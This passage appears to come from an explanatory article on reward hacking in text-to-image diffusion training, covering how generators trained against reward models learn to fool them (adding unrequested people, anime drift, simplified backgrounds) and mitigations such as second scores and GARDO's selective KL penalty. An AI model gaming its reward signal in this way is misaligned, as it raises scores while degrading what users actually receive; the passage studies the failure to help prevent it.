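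A generator's estimate of what is typical can also be wrong. Researchers used a language model to search for realistic text that would fool a classifier meant to detect descriptions of injury. They reported informally that a small language model often failed to exclude nonsense. With a badly chosen threshold, the search returned strings of seemingly random words that fooled both models, since the classifier rated them harmless and the language model rated them fairly probable. A larger language model should be harder to fool in this way, but the researchers gave no measurements.

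### A generator trained on the score

Many developers change the generator itself. They adjust its weights θ to maximise

the average of r(G_θ(z)) over random codes z.

When the generator is trained against the score, its input codes stay ordinary, but the set of images it can produce changes with its weights. That set can come to include images that fool the score, so the original generator's limits no longer protect against them. According to *Reward-Instruct* (2025), the results without a restraint can "resemble adversarial attacks on the reward models", which are scoring models used for training.

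Researchers call this reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as a rise in scores while people judge the images to be worse. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the term for a different failure, in which the generator produces very few distinct images. The paper proves that this collapse is unavoidable when training maximises only the average score, because a generator gets the highest average by always drawing whatever scores best. This would happen even if the scores were perfectly accurate, so lost variety alone doesn't show that the generator has fooled the scoring model.

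A second score can help distinguish real improvement from fooling the scoring model. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training score and a separate measure of human preference rose together at first, but the separate measure later stalled or fell. The generator had started adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, because the reward model tended to give higher scores to pictures of people. The generated images also drifted towards an anime style.

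That reward model was built from a diffusion model. *DiT-Reward* (2026) also built one this way and compared it with a reward model built from a vision-language model, which relates images to text. Training against either led to reward hacking at a similar stage. Faces and objects turned to the front and became rigid, invented details accumulated, and the images followed the prompts less closely. Building the reward model from a generative model therefore did not prevent reward hacking.

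Scores that seem more objective can fail sooner. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained diffusion models on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects are in the picture. The objects appeared, but backgrounds became simpler or vanished. Adding a score for human preference brought back richer scenes. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that each score is typically designed to capture one aspect of quality, such as aesthetic appeal or the match between image and prompt. A combination of scores can still miss a flaw that none of them measures.

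The usual safeguard is the KL penalty from the guidance formula, which keeps the trained generator close to the original one but also slows improvement in the score. *GARDO* (2025) therefore applies the penalty only to the images whose scores are most uncertain. In its experiments, penalising about 10% of images was enough to prevent reward hacking. The method relies on the uncertainty estimate being high where the score is wrong, so it could miss a confident mistake like CLIP's waffle iron.

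*GARDO* also periodically makes the current generator the reference in place of the original, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later improvement. Each stage stays close to the one before, but many small moves can still take the generator far from the images it first learned.
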